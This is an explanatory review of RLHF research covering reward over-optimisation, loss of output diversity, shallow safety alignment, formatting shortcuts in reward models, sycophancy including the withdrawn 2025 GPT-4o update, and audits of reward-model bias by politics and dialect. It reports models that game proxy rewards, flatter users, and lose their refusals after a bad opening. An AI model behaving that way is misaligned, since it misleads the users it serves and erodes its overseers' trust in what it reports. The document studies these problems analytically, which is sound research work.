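They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For pairs of responses to test prompts, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's. With $\beta=1$ and a threshold of 0.3, Llama's divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, or about 29%. At $\beta=0.1$, it fell by only 13%. In the best result for OPT, the divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68, or 41%.

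A divergence of 1.57 is still far from a match. If raters split 74 to 26, a policy that always produced the *less* popular response would have a divergence of only 1.35. The method also lengthened Llama's average response from 108 tokens to 254 and lowered its measured entropy from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is meant to increase variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses that already have high probability under the reference model. The experiment supports the claim that the policy's odds can move closer to the reward model's, but it doesn't show that people received a wider range of answers.

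Even with perfect matching, many users would not receive the response their group usually prefers. If the policy in the running example produced A 74% of the time, regardless of who was asking, 64% of users would receive their group's usual preference. A policy that always produced A would raise this to 80%, but the same 20% of users would lose out every time. Xiao and colleagues intend matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, so a developer would also have to identify those prompts.

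### When the score rises and quality falls

Magnification can happen even with a perfect reward model, unlike over-optimisation, which happens because reward models are imperfect. In over-optimisation, the policy's score keeps rising as it trains, but beyond some point the quality of its responses falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of paid human labellers. They called its score the gold score. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of those to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

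The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given proxy. (They call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this $\beta$ isn't the KL penalty.) The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and any further training makes the responses worse. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

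Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would. In that case, $\beta$ only determines how far the policy moves from its starting point, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Recent work has repeated the experiment with stronger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement in gold score grows roughly as

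$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results. It implies that a developer should let the policy move further from its starting point as the data grow, but only in proportion to the logarithm of $M$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would justify doubling $K$ and would raise the achievable improvement by about 41% (own arithmetic, ignoring the formula's constants). More data therefore helps, but with steeply diminishing returns.

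Newer kinds of reward have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a policy on medical questions against a rubric-based reward and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%. The problem also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits the win rates of policies trained directly on preferences, as in DPO.

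*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a flawed reward model doesn't always produce this curve. The errors do damage when they favour responses that the policy can learn to produce. Retraining the reward model with new human feedback on the policy's latest responses can correct some of these errors. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

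In the studies by Gao and by Aouad, the gold standard is a single model that represents one set of preferences. If that model scored A above B, the rise from 74% to 99.997% would count as pure improvement. A policy can therefore be far from over-optimised by this measure and still give a minority almost nothing it wants.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

A reward model can also train a policy poorly because its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the responses the current policy tends to produce all receive similar scores. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences in reward, so when those differences are tiny, each update barely changes the policy.

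Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often. The slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of the better response is then a quarter of the gap between their rewards. If one reward model gives a gap of 0.8 and another gives 0.008, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.002. Both models rank the pair correctly, so their accuracy is the same, but the policy learns a hundred times more slowly with the second. A less accurate reward model whose rewards are more spread out can therefore produce a better policy in the same training time.

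Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example, but it would also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward by the same factor. Rescaling wouldn't help much if the reward model separated good responses from terrible ones but barely distinguished among those the policy produces. The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found benchmark accuracy to be a weak predictor of PPO results.

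When annotators disagree about a prompt, widening the gaps between the rewards for different responses to speed up training makes the reward model less well calibrated and moves the policy further towards the majority's response.

### How much variety do models lose?

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Robert Kirk and others found that models gave less varied responses after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, both when answering the same prompt repeatedly and when answering different prompts.

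Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published training data. They generated 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the diversity of the base model, which has had no post-training.

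| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while learning to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model and trained on examples from more sources, which restored some of the variety before DPO removed it again. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and lost little variety, but it was much less capable. Its variants solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

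Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct responses alone to find how much of the loss was a narrowing of correct answers. The share was less than 10% on one programming test, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The post-trained models also used varied wording to express nearly identical content, so counting distinct words would have missed most of the loss.

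*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) extended the concern from single models to the whole field, reporting that models of many families and sizes give similar answers to open-ended questions. In the best-known example, answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" reportedly fell into two clusters. Similarity between companies' models would matter for people with minority tastes, who couldn't get a different answer by switching products.

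*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the central results and found them weaker than they appeared. Several methods of analysis contradicted the two clusters. The original comparison also used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, but answers to the same question naturally resemble each other more than answers to different ones. Some excess similarity remained after the re-analysis allowed for this. The paper doesn't claim to settle whether the effect is real, so the between-model result is best treated as plausible but of uncertain size.

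### How much of the loss comes from preference data?

One explanation, from Zhang and others' 2025 work on a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, is that people tend to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that raters favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce this typicality bias.

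The optimal-policy formula shows how a mild bias could have a large effect. Suppose raters' scores include a bonus of $w\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for familiar responses. The policy then raises the reference probability to the power $1+w/\beta$. Take two equally good jokes that the reference policy tells 60% and 40% of the time. With $w=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the power is 6, and the trained policy tells the first joke 92% of the time (own arithmetic, with an invented value of $w$). This can happen even if the raters all agree, each liking both jokes but slightly preferring the more familiar one.

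*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes the policy towards a single answer, and that the KL penalty only resists this. Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because it passes on the reference policy's bias. These accounts are compatible because, in the formula for two responses, the reward term pushes the policy towards the higher score, while the reference term keeps any variety and skew the starting model had. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a small $\beta$ can cause further collapse when the model can't represent the ideal policy, since the closest policy it can represent may be concentrated on a few high-scoring responses.

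The Olmo results show that a model can lose most of its variety before preference training begins. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Both can be true if the outcome depends on the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports this explanation, because fine-tuning in its experiments made outputs either more or less varied, depending on the model and dataset.

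Preference data probably explains part of the loss of diversity, and in some models a small part. The Olmo study doesn't show how much human raters contribute, because its main reinforcement learning stage used automatically checkable rewards and some of its DPO data came from AI judges. A developer who recruited more varied raters but fine-tuned on the outputs of two teacher models might see very little improvement.

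Some of the variety may also be hidden rather than lost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several responses, such as jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time, when the trained model is in use, can't solve the problem alone. They found that turning off the model's written reasoning didn't restore variety, but that test is narrower than their conclusion.

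None of these measurements shows whose views disappear. On prompts from PRISM, in which people asked about values and controversies, Think's responses were 78% less varied in meaning than the base model's, but they still contradicted one another fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence. A model could look diverse by rewording one opinion many times, or look collapsed even though its few standard answers cover every major position.

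## What is shallow alignment, and does narrow feedback cause it?

People use "shallow alignment" for two problems. In shallow safety alignment, training changes how a model begins its response to a harmful request but changes little of what follows. In shortcut learning, a reward model rewards surface features such as length, formatting or agreement, which predict raters' choices but aren't what the raters wanted. Narrow feedback can produce shortcuts, but it probably isn't why safety training is shallow.

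### Safety in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's behavior mainly in the first few tokens of a response, enough to produce a basic refusal. They tested models on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 judging the responses. The safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B usually opened with the same few words. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

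Much of the models' safety comes from these stock phrases. The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the base models had to continue from the opening words "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who apologise and refuse to do something don't usually then do it.

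To test whether safety training relies on this pattern, the researchers compared the two versions' predictions for every token of a harmful answer to each request. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence between the predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5. Safety of this kind is fragile because training changes the model's behaviour so little beyond the opening. These are all small models from 2023 and 2024, and current systems may differ.

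### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues suggest a cause of shallow alignment in each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals written by people, and nobody naturally writes a response that begins to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the reward model only scores responses that the policy produces. If the policy fails to open with a refusal once in 100,000 harmful requests, a training run that scores 30,000 responses to such requests will probably contain no such failure, so the policy learns nothing about what to do after a bad start.

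A perfect reward model wouldn't solve this. The optimal policy would favour responses that recover from a bad start, but PPO can't learn from responses it never samples.

In later work, Bach and colleagues argue that gradients, which determine how much each token in a training example changes the model, weaken at later positions in supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. Early tokens influence every prediction after them, so the parameters that produce them receive a signal from many terms in the loss. A late token contributes only to its own term, and its signal has to pass through a longer context. The KL figures show that later positions changed less, but not that weak gradients were the cause. In a related analysis of individual tokens, the researchers compared a base model from the Llama 3.1 release with an aligned model from Llama 3, so safety training may not account for all of the difference.

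Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more specific explanation. A language model tends to continue a response the way it began, so the base model can already predict much of a refusal once it has started. Training on tokens the model already expects changes it little, just as expected choices barely change a reward model's scores. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw output for that word has size 0.98, compared with 0.02 for a later word with a probability of 98%.

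Lyu and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning and DPO barely change the model's predictions at later positions when the tokens there are nearly certain. The proof applies only when the size and number of training steps are limited, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning against a reward model. Its main assumption, that later tokens are nearly certain, is also stronger than their measurements support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5.

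The argument may hold even when the base model is not nearly certain of the next word. Suppose that after "I cannot help with", the base model gives "that" a 50% chance, and half the refusals in the training data continue with "that". The examples with "that" and the examples without it push the model in opposite directions, and their effects cancel out on average. Training on the later part of a refusal therefore changes the model little whenever the base model already continues refusals much as the examples do.

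None of these explanations depends on who the raters were. Qi and colleagues tested a remedy that didn't involve new raters either: they added training examples in which a response starts badly and then turns into a refusal, which extended the effect of safety training to later tokens.

### How easily reward models learn shortcuts

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for formatting preferences in several datasets. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. When GPT-4 judged responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239. Both also favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

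Longer or better-organised responses may be better. To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers took responses with a given feature and made copies without it, producing 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time. Bold text can make a response easier to read, so the ideal figure isn't necessarily 50%, but a preference this strong could easily outweigh a difference in substance.

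They then measured how much biased data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They removed every example containing the feature from a filtered version of the UltraFeedback dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred response had the feature. The table shows how often the resulting reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, preferred the formatted version of otherwise identical responses.

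| Biased pairs added | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The filtered dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have a large effect because the researchers had removed all other evidence about the feature, and every pair they added pointed the same way. The number of pairs that differ in a feature matters more here than the size of the dataset.

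This suggests one way that narrow feedback could produce shortcuts. If only a few hundred pairs in a dataset differ in some feature, and two or three people rate most of them, the reward model could learn those people's taste. The experiment shows that reward models are sensitive enough for this to happen. But the researchers constructed the biased pairs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a small pool of raters has this effect.

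The policy can then magnify the bias. After DPO, Llama-3-8B used more bold text and lists with every reward model tested, including the one trained on data without either feature. The effect was stronger in iterative DPO, where the reward model labels new responses from the current policy in each round. One round with 20,000 prompts, starting from a model that used less formatting, had about as much effect as ordinary DPO with 60,000, and further rounds increased the effect. PPO also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. Adding a list is much easier than improving an argument, so the extra formatting is a particularly visible form of the over-optimisation described in the previous section.

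### Correcting for shortcuts

Deleting the affected examples works poorly when the feature is common. Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of their pairs to eliminate examples with bold text and lists. The resulting reward model had almost no bias for or against either, but its accuracy on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

They did better by keeping the data and training the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, whose sum predicts the rater's choice. An extra term in the loss penalizes correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. This cut the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on the difficult chat questions rose slightly to 72.8%.

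Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tackle several shortcuts at once. (They call their method PRISM, but it has no connection with the PRISM dataset.) A program measures each response's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The training loss then includes two additions:

- A margin asks for a wider reward gap when the two responses have similar shortcut features, because the rater's choice is then more likely to reflect something else.
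- A penalty applies when rewards rise or fall with any of the measured features across a batch of responses.

The margin is small. Its weight never exceeds 0.1, so at most it makes a reward gap of 0.8 count as 0.7, which lowers the predicted probability from 69% to 67%.

With Llama-3 8B, the method scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training and 87.0 for the best rival method tested. On RM-Bench, which tests for reliance on style, the corrected model's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But its average accuracy was 71.0%, only slightly higher than the 70.1% of a Skywork reward model of the same size. It was right on 90.6% of the easy pairs and 46.9% of the hard ones, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. This gap suggests that style still influenced its rewards considerably.

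The method corrects only for features that someone has listed and measured, and choosing those features takes judgement. Ye and colleagues include helpfulness among the qualities that GPT-4o rates, which is odd because helpfulness is one of the main things a reward model is supposed to reward. As with the length correction described earlier, removing a correlation can also remove credit that a response deserves.

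### Learning from half a response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) connect the two meanings of shallow alignment by testing how much of each response a reward model needs to be trained on. They cut off the end of every response in a preference dataset, trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model based on Gemma-2B on the rest, and tested it on RewardBench. The table gives the overall accuracy for each dataset. In SHP, people both wrote the responses and chose between them.

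| Dataset | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Training on the first half of each response worked at least as well as training on full responses for three of the four datasets, and slightly worse for UltraFeedback. The SHP result makes it unlikely that the pattern occurs only in text written by language models.

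Accuracy changed more in individual categories than it did overall. With the Skywork data, keeping only the first 40% of each response raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 70.4% to 81.0% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4%. With the RLHFlow data, keeping the first half raised accuracy on reasoning from 59.8% to 83.7%, while accuracy on chat and safety fell slightly. The later part of a response evidently contained information that was useful for some questions and misleading for others.

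DPO gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork data and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of a standard baseline. The win rate, adjusted for length, was 21.5% before training. It rose to 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% on the first half of each response, and 24.9% on the first 40%. After training on only the first quarter, it was 21.1%, no better than before training.

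In another test on UltraFeedback, they fitted separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses and 70.5% with only the first tenth of each response. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth was enough to achieve a little over half of the improvement over chance.

The labels can therefore often be predicted from the opening, but raters may still have considered the whole response. A response that starts well usually continues well, so reading the rest might not change their choice. Length may also help predict the labels. The cuts appear to be proportional, so responses of 400 and 200 words become 200 and 100 words, and the reward model can still learn to favor the longer one. Cutting every response to the same number of tokens would better test whether the opening contains most of the evidence about quality.

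Qi, Qiu and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model on 1,000 ordinary instructions, and again found the greatest difference in the early tokens. They then generated responses using the trained model for the opening and the reference model for the rest. This gave higher rewards for a given KL divergence than blending the two models throughout.

The reward model in this test appears to be the one that Zhang and colleagues found chose bold text in 95.5% of pairs. Almost any model will finish a bulleted list once the response has started one, so a few early tokens could account for much of the reward for formatting. Rewarding a shortcut feature such as formatting could therefore also make the change to the policy shallow.

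### Sycophancy as a shortcut

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. It can be a shortcut because raters may prefer an agreeable response even though they wouldn't want to be misled. The best-known early evidence comes from a 2023 study by Sharma and others. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they labelled features of responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and found that people tended to prefer responses that matched their beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds that training against a reward model in the same study sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

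More recent evidence suggests a weaker effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* re-examines HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem.

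Reinforcement learning can still magnify a weak tendency, in either direction. Under the assumptions of the previous section's table, with $\beta=0.1$, the policy produces the more agreeable of two responses 88% of the time if raters choose it 55% of the time, but only 12% of the time if they choose it 45% of the time (own arithmetic). This fits a result by Shapira and Benade, reported in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), that whether RLHF makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the bias in the comparisons.

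It is harder to say how much of the sycophancy in actual models comes from preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence is mostly observational, and that it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

Preference comparisons can teach a reward model to distinguish better answers from more agreeable ones when the accurate response is the less agreeable one and the raters know which is accurate. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because asking which response is better doesn't separate the two qualities. Collecting more answers to that question may leave a shared bias in place, but the paper's claim is too strong, since the bias varies with how the comparisons were collected and whether the user was right.

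### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because it had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes responses that validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had recognised a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

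The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, alongside changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes.

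A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weighting could have this effect. Suppose the reference policy produces a flattering response and an honest one equally often, and the flattering response scores 0.5 lower on the primary reward and 0.4 higher on the user-feedback reward. If both rewards count fully, the flattering response is 0.1 behind, and a policy with $\beta=0.1$ produces it 27% of the time. If the weight on the primary reward falls to 70%, the flattering response is 0.05 ahead, and the policy produces it 62% of the time.

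OpenAI's checks before release had the same blind spot. The update did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The user trial measured whether people liked the model, so it couldn't show whether they liked it for the wrong reasons.

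In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said a single default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users and promised more ways to customise the model. Customisation would help people who want different styles, but it might not reduce sycophancy, since some users may choose the personality that agrees with them most.

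### What a representative pool of raters would change

A representative pool of raters would probably leave safety alignment just as shallow. Almost everyone would prefer a refusal over instructions for a serious crime, so a wider pool would give much the same labels. A wider pool might change which borderline requests the model refuses, or how politely it refuses them. But the policy would still rarely sample a bad opening, and the later part of a refusal would still be easy to predict. This conclusion is inferred from the proposed mechanisms, since none of these studies compared the depth of safety training under different pools of raters.

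A reward model should rely less on shortcuts that come from one group's taste as its pool of raters becomes more diverse. Zhang and colleagues blame imperfect reward models partly on the small number and limited diversity of raters, though they didn't vary either. Their best evidence comes from AI feedback. When GPT-4 labels a whole dataset, it is in effect a single rater, and it favoured emojis and links when Chatbot Arena's users did not. If many different people had provided the labels, the reward model would have been less likely to learn those preferences.

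Shortcuts that most people share would remain even with a representative pool of raters. Chatbot Arena's users aren't a representative sample, but there are far more of them than OpenAI's 40 contractors, and they still favoured longer, more heavily formatted responses. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data behind the GPT-4o update also came from a very large user base. If 70% of the public prefers the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model trained on a representative pool's ratings will learn that preference.

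Changing the question raters are asked may reduce shared shortcuts more than changing the raters. GPT-4 labelled both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. In AlpacaEval it gave a general preference, and the preferred responses were 36% longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback it rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following separately, and the preferred responses were only 13% longer. The prompts and responses also differed, so the question may not fully explain why the gap was smaller. To test this more cleanly, researchers could have several groups of people judge the same responses under both kinds of instruction, then train a reward model and a policy on each set of labels.

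## Whose views do trained reward models favour?

Because preference datasets often don't identify their raters, researchers usually can't trace a reward model's preferences back to particular people. They can instead audit the finished model by using it to score different answers to questions on which groups disagree, then checking whose answers score well. Audits have found skews by region, education, politics, dialect, religion and country. Researchers usually suspect narrow preference data, but some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on.

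### How an audit works

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave reward models questions from public opinion surveys, each paired with one possible answer at a time. A softmax then turns the scores for question $q$ into a distribution over its answers:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The survey provides a comparable distribution for each group, the share of its members who chose each answer. Elle divides the distance between the two distributions by the largest distance possible, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over all the questions, so a perfect match scores 1.

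Suppose the possible answers are "good", "neither" and "bad", and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group's members split 50%, 30% and 20%, their answers would have to move an average of 0.275 steps along the scale to match the reward model. The largest possible move is two steps, so the alignment is 1 − 0.275/2, or about 0.86.

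A common problem with giving a chatbot survey questions is that it may refuse to answer or reply with something that isn't one of the options. Auditing the reward model avoids this because a reward model scores every answer.

### Which groups come closest

Elle audited seven open reward models on four datasets. PRISM and OpinionQA cover opinions, while BBQ and StereoSet test for stereotypes. OpinionQA has 493 questions from Pew Research surveys, with answers from 60 groups of Americans.

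Alignment with people's views overall depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models were similar in which groups they matched better or worse. On OpinionQA, the average Spearman correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

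The models agreed most on the order of income groups (correlation 0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and much less on ethnic groups (0.30). The correlation for US citizens and non-citizens was only 0.05, but this makes the disagreement look greater than it was. With two groups, any two models either agree completely or disagree completely, and the average is 0.05 when five of the seven models put the groups in one order and two in the other (own arithmetic).

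The models differed more in how they scored stereotypes. Each BBQ question has a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped one, and one saying that the answer is unknown. One reward model never scored "unknown" highest, while another usually did. On StereoSet, some models favoured stereotyped sentences and others showed no preference, even against sentences that made no sense in context.

Elle also tried to change the models' opinions by prompting. The prompts described a person, told the model to answer as a member of a group, or included a survey question with the group's answer filled in. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard scale), and most models matched the target group better without the prompt. This is good evidence that a developer can't remove the skew just by adding a sentence to the input. It doesn't show that further training would fail too, since ordinary preference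 data does little to train a reward model to follow instructions about whose taste to adopt.

### Audits that find a tilt to the left

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

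The political tilt varied by topic. The summed regression coefficients put left-leaning statements on climate change roughly 1.4 points ahead of right-leaning ones, but right-leaning statements on tax about 0.1 points ahead (own arithmetic).

Elle's finding isn't the opposite of this one, because Southerners with less formal education are a politically mixed group. Both studies tested UltraRM-13B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The questions also differed. Pew's surveys cover science and personal relationships as well as politics, and their answers are short phrases such as "a somewhat good thing". The political statements are full sentences written by a language model, and those for one side may be more persuasive than those for the other.

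The studies also converted scores into opinions differently, which alone could produce both results from the same reward model. If the model scores a left-leaning answer 0.2 higher than a right-leaning one, Fulay and colleagues would count this as a tilt to the left. The softmax turns the same gap into a 55% to 45% split in favour of the left-leaning answer. If one group chooses that answer 45% of the time and another chooses it 90%, Elle's measure puts the reward model closer to the first group, although most of that group prefer the right-leaning answer.

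Reinforcement learning would then reverse the result. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives the left-leaning answer 88% of the time, which is almost exactly what the second group wants. The KL penalty makes the trained policy depend on the size of the reward gaps between responses as well as their ranking. Elle overlooks this when arguing that reward models that rank responses the same way will train the same language model.

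When a reward model's scores are close together, the softmax gives every answer a similar probability, so the groups closest to the model will tend to be those whose own answers are most evenly spread. Elle's ranking of groups may partly reflect this. Comparing it with the ranking from a hypothetical model that gives every answer the same score would help check. If the two rankings were similar, Elle's would depend more on how evenly each group's answers are spread than on differences in the reward models' scores.

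Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on four datasets of true and false statements, such as scientific facts, using base models of three sizes. They first removed the small amount of political content they found, but in 11 of the 12 combinations the reward model still gave left-leaning statements higher scores. To test whether differences in style explained the tilt, they trained a very simple model that could learn only short sequences of words, and found this explanation plausible for only one dataset. They left the cause open. Because the tilt appeared without any training on raters' preferences, a political tilt in a reward model is weak evidence about its raters' politics.

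### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used fixed rules to translate the prompts and responses in 1,843 RewardBench examples into AAL. All 17 models then chose the correct response less often. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

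In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the question was in mainstream English. When the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and both responses were also in African American Language (AAL), it scored "1234" higher.

When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 reward models also scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in AAL, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training on such scores would push a policy towards mainstream English even when the user writes in AAL.

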